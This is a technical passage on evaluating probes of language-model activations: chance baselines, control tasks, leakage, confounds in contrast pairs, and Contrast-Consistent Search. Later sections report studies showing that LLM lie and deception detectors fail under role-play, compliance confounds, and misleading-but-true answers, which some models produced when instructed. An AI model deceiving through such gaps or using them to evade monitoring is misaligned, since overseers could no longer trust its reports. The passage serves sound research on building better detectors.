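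In their TruthfulQA experiments, Zou and colleagues chose the direction's sign and best layer without using the test questions. For the first source of training examples, they used 25 validation examples from another benchmark, and for the second they used five extra generated examples. For the third, they reused the examples that had produced the direction. Choosing with so few examples could easily lead to a poor layer, since a direction that orders pairs at random gets all five pairs right or all five wrong one time in sixteen. But this error would tend to lower the TruthfulQA scores, because the test questions had no influence on the choice.

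*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a comparison of about 1,500 probes on one language model, has a similar safeguard, since it selects the best probe on validation data and reports that probe's results on test data. It counts several methods as unsupervised but uses labels to set their signs, which it discloses in a footnote added after a reader asked. For two datasets without groups of competing answers, it reports accuracy at the best threshold on the ROC curve, which probably makes those figures somewhat optimistic.

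### Why 50% is often the wrong baseline

A random direction, unlike a coin flip, responds to whatever differs between the members of a pair. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested the starting directions of Contrast-Consistent Search without training them. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy, with the sign chosen on the test labels as in the original evaluation. The post therefore calls a 50% baseline misleading.

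A simple model shows how this can happen. Write the difference in activation between the members of a pair, x⁺ − x⁻, as

d = m + ε

where m is the same vector for every pair and ε is noise that averages zero. Let r = |m|/√E|ε|², the length of the shared part relative to the typical length of the noise. Now draw a random direction w whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. It orders a pair correctly if w·m + w·ε is positive.

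The first term, w·m, is the same for every pair. Across random directions it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation |m|, so it can be written as |m|Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The second term varies between pairs. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, its variance is close to E|ε|² for almost any w, and its distribution is roughly normal. Once the sign of w is set so that w·m is positive, the direction therefore orders a share

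Φ(r|Z|)

of pairs correctly. To average this over random directions, let V be a second standard normal variable, independent of Z. Then Φ(r|Z|) is the probability that V is below r|Z|. Plot |Z| on the horizontal axis and V on the vertical one. The angle of this point is equally likely to be anywhere between −90° and 90°, and V is below r|Z| when the angle is below arctan(r). The average is therefore

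(π/2 + arctan(r)) / π = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π

The next table compares this average with the accuracy of m itself, assuming that the noise is spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, in which case m orders Φ(r√1000) of pairs correctly:

| r | Random direction, sign set correctly | Direction m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 53.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 64.8% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 75.0% | over 99.9% |
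| 2 | 85.2% | over 99.9% |

The accuracies of individual random directions vary widely around these averages. At r = 1 they are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, so one in five random directions orders more than 90% of pairs correctly. Many unrelated directions would reach 95% on such pairs, so reaching it is an easy test for a fitted direction. At r = 0.1, a direction would be very unlikely to reach 95% by luck, provided there are enough pairs.

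The model is only a rough guide. Activations usually vary much more along some dimensions than others, so w·ε may be large for one random direction and small for another, and the average may not match the formula. But another experiment in the same post is consistent with the model, in which removing m leaves only noise. After the author removed the component of the activations along the difference between the mean true and mean false activations, the accuracy of both Contrast-Consistent Search and supervised training fell to about 50%. Before the removal, the author had found 20 mutually perpendicular directions with similar accuracies on most datasets, which is possible if each has a component along m.

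One of the original method's authors replied that he doubted random directions would do so well for most models and datasets, and recalled them scoring close to chance in one narrow setting. He added that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%, so the trained directions were still much better. The disagreement is easy to resolve for any particular set of pairs by scoring it with a thousand random directions, which takes very little computation.

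Dividing a probe's accuracy by the best available accuracy can also hide the chance baseline. *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy as a share of the best accuracy from probes trained on the test dataset itself. Of the probes from the middle and later layers, 36% recovered over 80%. Random guessing recovers about half of the best accuracy when that best is 99%, but 83% when it is 60%. When readers raised this problem, the author replied that the best accuracies had seemed sensible but were not in the post.

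### Random directions as a reported baseline

If nobody sets the signs of the random directions, their expected average AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the data, because w and −w are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The spread is more useful, as is the result after the researcher chooses signs and layers for the random directions in the same way as for the probe. For correlations between probe scores and what models write, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws one random direction per layer in each of ten runs and reports the largest value across the runs as the baseline.

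Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compare a probe for QwQ-32B with random directions in the validation appendix of *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a paper on whether models recognize tests. They used 400 texts from either the testing or the deployment of AI systems. They built the probe from 280 of these by appending both possible answers, "Testing" and "Deployment", to each text and averaging the differences in activation at the answer letter. They then scored the other 120 texts with no answer appended. At layer 63 the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.48 ± 0.10 for ten random directions at the same layer.

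This large difference somewhat overstates the evidence. Layer 63 was selected from 63 candidate layers for having the highest AUROC on those 120 texts, while the random directions were not selected this way. If ± 0.10 is a standard deviation, and random AUROCs varied as much at every layer and independently across layers, the best of 63 would average about 0.72. Correlation between layers would lower that average. The probe still beats this stricter baseline, but by much less than 0.33. With 60 texts in each class, AUROCs for scores unrelated to the label would have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so some random directions probably reflected real differences between the two kinds of text.

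Feng and colleagues also chose the threshold on the 120 evaluation texts, by maximizing TPR − FPR, and got a balanced accuracy of 0.767. The Gaussian formula predicts a best balanced accuracy of 0.736 from this AUROC, or about four fewer correct texts. Fitting the threshold to chance features of the sample could explain the difference, as could scores that aren't normally distributed. Feng and colleagues call the classification descriptive, and estimating this threshold's error rates would require a new set of texts.

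### Shuffled labels and words alone

A shuffled-label baseline repeats the whole fitting procedure after randomly reassigning the training labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. If the probe still beats chance, the evaluation is probably flawed, for example because the test labels influenced a choice about the probe.

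For contrast pairs, the researcher shuffles by swapping the labels within randomly chosen training pairs. If the differences share a large m and the swaps leave slightly more pairs in one orientation than the other, the difference in means will still contain some of m, with a random sign. In the model above with r = 1, such a direction usually orders nearly all held-out pairs correctly or nearly all of them wrongly. The average over many shuffles is 50%, but a single shuffle could give 98%, so researchers should report the range over many shuffles. Swapping exactly half the pairs removes m, and the fitted direction then behaves like a random one.

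Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe has learned something superficial. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows this with a test in which probes identified one of ten emotions from descriptions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Classifier using only word frequencies | 54.6% |
| Probe on the model's initial token embeddings | 54.5% |
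| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The best probe scores 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline and 9 points above a classifier that sees only the words. Both comparisons are valid, but only the second shows how much the model's processing adds to information already in the vocabulary. A words-only classifier should train and test on the same split as the probe, as this one did and as Schwarz's did for harmful requests.

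Schwarz describes another baseline for pairs. He keeps all texts and scores fixed, shuffles the harmless requests among the pairs in the same category, and recomputes the pairwise accuracy. If accuracy is no higher on the true pairs than on the shuffled ones, the specific pairing adds nothing beyond matching by category.

### Control tasks

A probe with many parameters may learn a task from its training data even if the representation doesn't make the answer easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to measure this. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing individual words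 and memorizing their tags.

They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first ELMo layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer, first ELMo layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorizing words. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

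*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag, is fairly trivial and doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control task measures only the probe. When it replaced the trained language model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it tested. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorize, and either may cause low selectivity.

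A similar control is possible for contrast pairs. The researcher flips a coin for each topic to decide which member of its pairs counts as positive, trains a probe on some pairs from every topic, and tests it on the rest. A probe that orders these test pairs well can memorize topics. Giving each pair its own random label would not test for memorization, because a new pair's label would be unpredictable and every probe would score about 50%.

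With contrast pairs, high selectivity does not show that the representation encodes the target property. If every harmful request is longer than its harmless partner, a direction that tracks length will do well on the real task and badly on the control, and so have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property.

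### Leakage between training and test pairs

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the training procedure. With contrast pairs, this mostly happens through texts that resemble each other. A logistic regression probe with 4,096 coordinates and 200 training pairs can usually fit its training labels perfectly, including their accidents, and it will then tend to give the right answer for a near-copy of a training pair. If a fifth of the held-out pairs are near-copies that the probe always orders correctly, and it orders 70% of the others correctly, the reported accuracy is

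0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

Exact duplicates are easy to remove. Schwarz normalized the text of his four sets, then compared both single requests and whole pairs across them. For a related experiment, he excluded 12 of 163 pairs because they also appeared in an earlier version of another set. Paraphrases are harder to catch, but a researcher can search for them by comparing each held-out text with its closest training texts and reading the most similar matches.

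Splitting the members of a pair between training and test can instead make accuracy too low. The held-out member resembles its partner in everything except the concept, but has the opposite label. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training text would therefore get nearly all such inputs wrong. Both members should stay on the same side of the split, including in cross-validation, as they do in Schwarz's experiment. If a direction's sign is also fitted, he fits it on the training part of each fold.

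Pairs from one template should stay on the same side of the split, for the same reason as near-copies. Suppose a researcher fills ten templates with the same ten topics and splits the 100 pairs at random. Nearly every template and topic will appear in both the training and test sets, so the result estimates accuracy on new combinations of familiar templates and topics. Most readers will take it as an estimate for new wording. Holding out two templates leaves 80 pairs for training and 20 for testing, and repeating this with the other templates eventually tests all 100. To test new wording and new topics together, the researcher can hold out two templates and two topics. This leaves 64 pairs for training and only 4 for testing, because the other 32 share a template or topic with each set and must be left out. This design therefore needs many more templates and topics to be useful.

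The researcher should use the same grouping when choosing a layer. Otherwise, the choice may favour layers where template wording is easiest to read. Some studies hold out larger units. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves whole scenario types out of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its direction from 16 pairs and measures AUROC on prompts from separate datasets, including a benchmark not used for calibration. But no split removes a marker that distinguishes the members of every pair, such as the word "dishonest" in all the negative prompts.

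## Features that differ within every pair besides the concept

If the word "dishonest" appears in every negative prompt and no positive one, a direction that responds only to that word orders every pair correctly. Testing a thousand more pairs built the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 100%. Researchers call such a feature a confound. It can be an instruction word, a final "yes" or "no", tone, or length.

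### Three kinds of pair

A small model shows which pairs can expose a confound. The concept has the value +1 in the positive member and −1 in the negative one. A marker, which stands for the confound, also has the value +1 or −1 in each text. The score is

score = a·concept + b·marker

so a is the direction's response to the concept and b its response to the marker. The difference between the two members depends on how the researcher built the pair:

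| Marker | Example with length as the marker | Positive score | Negative score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the concept | Long harmful request, short harmless one | a + b | −a − b | 2(a + b) |
| Equal in both members | Two long requests | a + b | −a + b | 2a |
| Reversed | Short harmful request, long harmless one | a − b | −a + b | 2(a − b) |

Pairs in which the marker agrees with the concept reveal only the sum a + b. A direction with a = 2 and b = 0 and a direction with a = 0 and b = 2 produce identical differences on all of them. To see what the other pairs add, give each score independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The pairwise accuracies are then:

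| Direction | Marker agrees | Marker equal | Marker reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.921 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.998 | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.760 | 0.079 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

A researcher can calculate a and b from the average differences:

a = (D_agree + D_reversed)/4

b = (D_agree − D_reversed)/4

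For the direction with a = 0.5, the averages are 4 and −2, from which we can recover a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The pairs with equal markers should then average 2a = 1. If they don't, the two effects are not additive, perhaps because the direction responds to the concept only when the marker is present.

Average differences are more informative than accuracies here. Without noise, a direction with a = 1 and b = 0.9 correctly orders every pair of all three kinds, even though nearly half of its response to the original pairs comes from the marker.

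### How Contrast-Consistent Search removes the answer word

Contrast-Consistent Search was an early attempt to deal with a known marker, the "yes" or "no" that differs within every pair. Burns and colleagues train its probe without labels, by looking for the lowest average of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

p⁺ and p⁻ are again the probabilities that the "yes" and "no" versions are true. The first term, the consistency loss, is small if the two add up to 1. The second, the confidence loss, is small if at least one of them is close to 0. Without the confidence loss, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time.

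| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe that gave 1 to every "yes" and 0 to every "no" would also have zero loss. Burns and colleagues prevent this by normalizing the "yes" and "no" activations separately, subtracting each group's mean.

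The model above shows why this works. Let y be +1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The "yes" version of a question then scores ay + b and the "no" version scores −ay − b. If half of the questions have the answer "yes", y averages zero, so the mean score is b for the "yes" versions and −b for the "no" versions. Subtracting these means leaves ay and −ay, so the answer rule, which picks the version with the higher probability, now depends only on truth.

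The method succeeds because "yes" is the true answer to half of the questions and the false answer to the rest. Ordinary labelled pairs may not be balanced this way. If every positive carries the marker, the mean of the positives is a + b and the mean of the negatives is −(a + b), so subtracting each group's mean from its members removes the concept along with the marker. Normalization therefore can't fix pairs in which the confound always matches the label.

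Contrast-Consistent Search averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe was evidently not just reproducing the model's answers.

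### Any feature of the question can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would be consistent under negation in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Take a feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

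p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0, and no probe can have a lower loss. The probe's averaged answer is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h, so it answers "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

Farquhar and colleagues' other theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. If a probe answers some questions differently from h, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions makes it give h's answers. The consistency loss stays the same, because the quantity it squares only changes sign. The original confidence loss can change, because it rewards low probabilities more than high ones. Farquhar and colleagues correct this bias by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which keeps the total loss the same.

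Normalization doesn't remove features of this kind. If h is true of half the questions, the "yes" versions score high for one half and low for the other, and subtracting their mean leaves that difference in place.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds. In one experiment, they used IMDb film reviews and completed each prompt with "positive" or "negative" to form a pair. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained Contrast-Consistent Search on activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, from 50 random starting points. They also tried two simpler unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering.

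Principal component analysis, k-means and Contrast-Consistent Search all classified the reviews well without the added words. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and many of the 50 Contrast-Consistent Search probes did so perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word that completes the prompt, rather than represent her opinion.

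In another experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the text to be classified, but it contained examples in which she gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes gave the answer Alice would give, though those probes were still accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

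Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments because the activations still contained the right answer, and "Banana" was random, so it didn't help predict the labels. Training with labels therefore keeps a probe from relying on features that vary independently of the concept, but it doesn't keep the probe from relying on the word "dishonest" when that word appears in every negative prompt.

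### Negated statements

A pair can also contain a confound that is harder to notice than an extra word. In "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Peru", the true statement also names a city and a country that often occur together. A direction that tracks this association orders such pairs correctly. Negation separates the two features:

| Pair, true statement first | City and country associated | Word "not" | Difference in score |
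|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway / Oslo is in Peru | Only in the true one | In neither | 2(a + b) |
| Oslo is not in Peru / Oslo is not in Norway | Only in the false one | In both | 2(a − b) |
| Oslo is in Norway / Oslo is not in Norway | In both | Only in the false one | 2(a − n) |
| Oslo is not in Peru / Oslo is in Peru | In neither | Only in the true one | 2(a + n) |

Here a is the response to truth, b the response to association and n the response to "not". The four statements determine all three numbers. They also provide a check, since the first two differences should add up to 4a, and so should the last two.

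Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, ran a test of this kind on LLaMA 30B. They trained small neural networks on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, nearly all of them affirmative. The probes did well on affirmative statements about subjects that were not in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested probes from three layers on two sets of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six results were worse than chance, so b in the table was probably larger than a.

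More varied training data helped little. Probes retrained on all the affirmative sets plus 550 labelled negations about companies still performed poorly on negated scientific facts, even though the training data included the affirmative version of every test statement.

They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The loss was very low, at 0.002 to 0.004 for linear probes, but accuracy was only 50–57% across all training runs. In two of the three layers, the neural network probes had learned to identify which member contained the negation, despite the normalization. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation only matches the two halves' mean and spread in each coordinate, so a nonlinear probe can probably still distinguish them by how the coordinates vary together.

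Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that further logical constraints would isolate truth. For any property C, the probability that a sentence is true and has C and the probability that it is false or lacks C always add up to 1, so "true and commonly believed" is as consistent under negation as "true".

### Later repairs

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the original normalization removes only the most salient difference within the pairs, and that the next most salient one may not be knowledge either. Its method, cluster-norm, can remove features such as "Banana" by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing within each. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" prompts, h is the same for the whole cluster, so subtracting the cluster's means removes it. But if the clusters happened to separate the prompts by their correct answers, the same step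 would remove truth.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, try to find all the features that differ within the pairs instead of removing the unwanted ones. They first tested why Contrast-Consistent Search works. On film reviews with Llama-2-7B, its accuracy was 87% with both losses, 81% with only the confidence loss, and 60% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, which may explain why Farquhar and colleagues kept finding the most prominent feature.

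After normalization, a feature that differs within a pair gives the two members opposite scores. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for the vector w, of length 1, that maximizes

−Σᵢ (w·xᵢ⁺)(w·xᵢ⁻)

The product is negative when partners have opposite scores, so the sum is large for directions that consistently separate them. Finding such directions is an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly, without a random starting point. The solution also includes further directions, all perpendicular to one another, and each direction's eigenvalue measures how strongly it separates the partners. One eigenvalue far above the rest indicates that the pairs differ in one main feature.

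On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue stood out, and its direction was 94% accurate. On COPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the larger one was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme scores along this direction and concluded that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of 30 runs of Contrast-Consistent Search.

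They also applied the method to affirmative and negated statements about cities, the same four-way design as the Oslo example. They found three main directions. One separated true from false statements, another tracked whether the statement would be true without its "not", and the third tracked whether the statement was negated.

The eigenvalues can reveal two features only if the features vary separately across the pairs. If the word "dishonest" appears in every negative, the differences contain only the combined effect of the word and the concept, and no calculation on those differences can separate the two. Someone also has to decide which direction represents truth, as Schouten and Bloem did for COPA by checking accuracy and reading examples.

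Another approach is to build the crossing into the test. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair harmful claims with safe ones and add both "Yes" and "No" to each, giving four texts per pair. A model that accepts the safe claim should score its "Yes" version high and the harmful claim's "Yes" version low. The paper's contradiction index, which measures failures of this pattern, is the product of the two "Yes" probabilities plus the product of the two "No" probabilities. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 for "Yes" and 0.08 and 0.86 for "No" give an index of 0.20. With 0.85 and 0.88 for "Yes" and 0.15 and 0.12 for "No", the index is 0.77.

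One of their datasets consists of claims and their negations. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful claims and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a direction that tracked only this word would do little better than chance. For a control set, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In larger models, this changed the average contradiction index by 0.322, compared with 0.073 between two ways of phrasing the original claims. They conclude that the probes respond to real negation, but the replacement removes both the word and its meaning, so this comparison alone can't show which mattered. The nearly even distribution of "not" is better evidence for their conclusion. The contradiction index averages also include only results above a minimum accuracy of 0.625, which leaves out the cases where the probes failed to separate the claims.

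### Detectors that respond to too much

A direction can order all three kinds of pair correctly and still respond to something that none of them contains. The 2024 Mistral-7B honesty detector from the first section is an example. On a scale where 1 means honest, about three-quarters of its token scores were above 0.8 when the model was asked for facts, and about three-quarters were below 0.1 when it was asked for lies. When the detector's developer compared 20 requests for fiction with 20 for factual writing, the fiction scored as much less honest.

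The detector also flagged "No" as an answer to "Do you like dogs?" but not "Yes". It rated even correct subtraction as less honest when the question involved "qubiots" instead of dollars. Adding fiction to the training pairs as an example of honesty corrected its response to fiction but not to reasoning questions.

### Lie detectors under role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test of confounds in lie detection so far. Three language models played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 answers in total. The first author checked that the assistant's answers were correct and the characters' answers false.

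In the original data, each false answer follows an instruction to play a character and each true answer follows the ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone identifies every false answer. A second version of the data removes this marker by placing both answers after the character prompt. Both answers in a pair now have the same prompt, but two other markers are reversed, because the true answer is now less likely than the false one and disobeys the instruction.

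In the original data, the model assigned the true answer a higher likelihood than the false one in 83.1% of pairs, averaged across characters. A "lie detector" that only compared likelihoods would therefore have an average pairwise accuracy of 83.1%.

They then built three small datasets, each with one marker reversed:

- For likelihood, the prompt contains a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After several rounds, the model finds the wrong answer more likely in every pair.
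- For a character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, and lets the model agree or disagree.
- For compliance, the prompt demands a particular format, such as square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a figure below 0.5 means that false answers tend to score as more truthful than true ones:

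| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
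| Honest and dishonest instructions, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played scenarios with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
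| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes perform well with their own prompts. However, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe drops from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers follow the character prompt. The model would not have written one of the answers after that prompt, but this alone doesn't explain the drop. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant prompt, the false answer was also out of place, yet the same probe had an AUROC of 0.991. The direction of the other markers seems to matter more.

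Compliance causes the most consistent failure on Llama. Only the "Are you being deceptive?" probe scores above 0.5, because its original developers reversed its sign from the intuitive one after looking at their results. With the intuitive sign, it would score 0.044 on compliance and 1.000 on belief, much like the probe in the row above it.

Results for the other two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, are more mixed. On Gemma 3, the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt reached 0.989 in the compliance test. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 in all three confound tests and 1.000 on answers with their own prompts, but its score fell to 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. Something other than the three tested confounds must have caused this drop, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds remain to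 be found.

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts. Some of its training prompts order the model to answer "No" whatever the question, then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest, so in these pairs, unlike the others, the honest answer is the one that disobeys the instruction and is less likely. Adding such pairs to the chat-format statements raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.975 on answers after the same character prompt.

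The perfect scores on the confound tests are limited evidence, because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confounds. The character test is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. In that test, the probe did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter was 0.693 when both answers followed the character prompt.

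Whether the older probes are wrong in these cases depends partly on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as a helpful assistant, because a falsehood may mislead a user whatever the reason for it. If lying requires an intention to deceive, an actor who says that the earth is flat is not lying, and a probe that doesn't flag the statement may be correct.

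### True statements that mislead

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether language models do this and whether truth probes detect it. He wrote 97 questions with three possible answers each. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, a model could choose the honest answer that it is a herbivore, the lie that it is a carnivore, or the true remark that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which misleadingly suggests that the hippopotamus is a predator.

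Berger instructed three models to mislead without saying anything false. After two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading but true answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama-3.1-8B for 67, and Mistral-7B for 22. Random choice would give about 32. Because the models were told to mislead and picked from a list, the experiment shows that some of them can tell such answers apart, but not that they would produce them unprompted.

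He then trained probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, minus those held out for validation and testing, and applied them to all three kinds of answer. Some probes learned from bare statements and others from statements placed after a question. These are the shares of answers that each probe flagged as false:

| Model | Training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
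| Llama | Bare statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Question and answer | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Question and answer | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Question and answer | 80% | 64% | 5% |

With bare statements, all three probes detected lies much better than misleading truths. For Gemma, when each lie was paired with its honest answer, the share of pairs the probe split the right way exceeded the share it split the wrong way by 66 percentage points. When each misleading truth was paired with its honest answer, the difference was only 30 points.

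The probes flagged surprisingly many misleading truths. A direction that tracked only truth would flag them about as often as honest answers. Berger suggests that falsehoods are easier to recognize as deceptive in a dialogue, which would explain why the probes detected more misleading truths after training on questions and answers. The probes may instead respond to answers that don't fit the question, such as the remark about African predators. Testing them on true but irrelevant answers that mislead nobody would help decide between these explanations.

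For a deception probe, falsity is one feature that can differ within every pair. When lies are paired with honest answers, the deceptive statement is also the false one. Pairing misleading truths with honest answers removes this difference because both statements are true. Pairing misleading truths with openly fictional statements reverses it because only the non-deceptive statement is false. A direction that passes only the test with lies may be a truth direction, in which case it would miss much of the deception that avoids falsehood.

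### Easy negatives

A confound can produce high pairwise accuracy without being present in every pair. In brain-decoding research, for example, a decoder receives a recording of a person's brain activity during one stimulus, such as a picture, and has to choose which of two candidate stimuli caused it. Suppose there are 18 stimuli in three categories of six, and the decoder can recognize only the category.

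There are 18 × 17/2 = 153 possible pairs of candidates. In 108 of them the candidates come from different categories, and the decoder is always right. In the other 45 they come from the same category, and it guesses. Its expected accuracy is

(108 + 45/2)/153 = 0.853

The decoder identifies the right stimulus in 85% of the comparisons without distinguishing any two stimuli in the same category. The relevant baseline is therefore 85%, not 50%. A decoder with 90% overall accuracy could be right on only 66% of same-category pairs if it got all the others right.

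If a probe direction orders a share e of the pairs correctly from an easy feature and orders the rest at chance, its expected accuracy is e + (1 − e)/2. Suppose that in 70 of 100 harmful–harmless pairs, only the harmful request names a weapon. A direction that responds only to weapon names would then have an expected accuracy of 85%. Reporting accuracy separately for the other 30 pairs would reveal this reliance on weapon names, since the direction's expected accuracy on them is 50%.

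### What good minimal pairs leave

Careful construction can remove many of these problems. In a minimal pair such as the two statements about Oslo, there is no instruction to detect, and both statements have the same grammar and almost the same length. The word "dishonest" or a difference in style therefore can't explain high accuracy on such pairs. Researchers can also remove most easy negatives by checking that negatives don't obviously differ from positives in topic or vocabulary.

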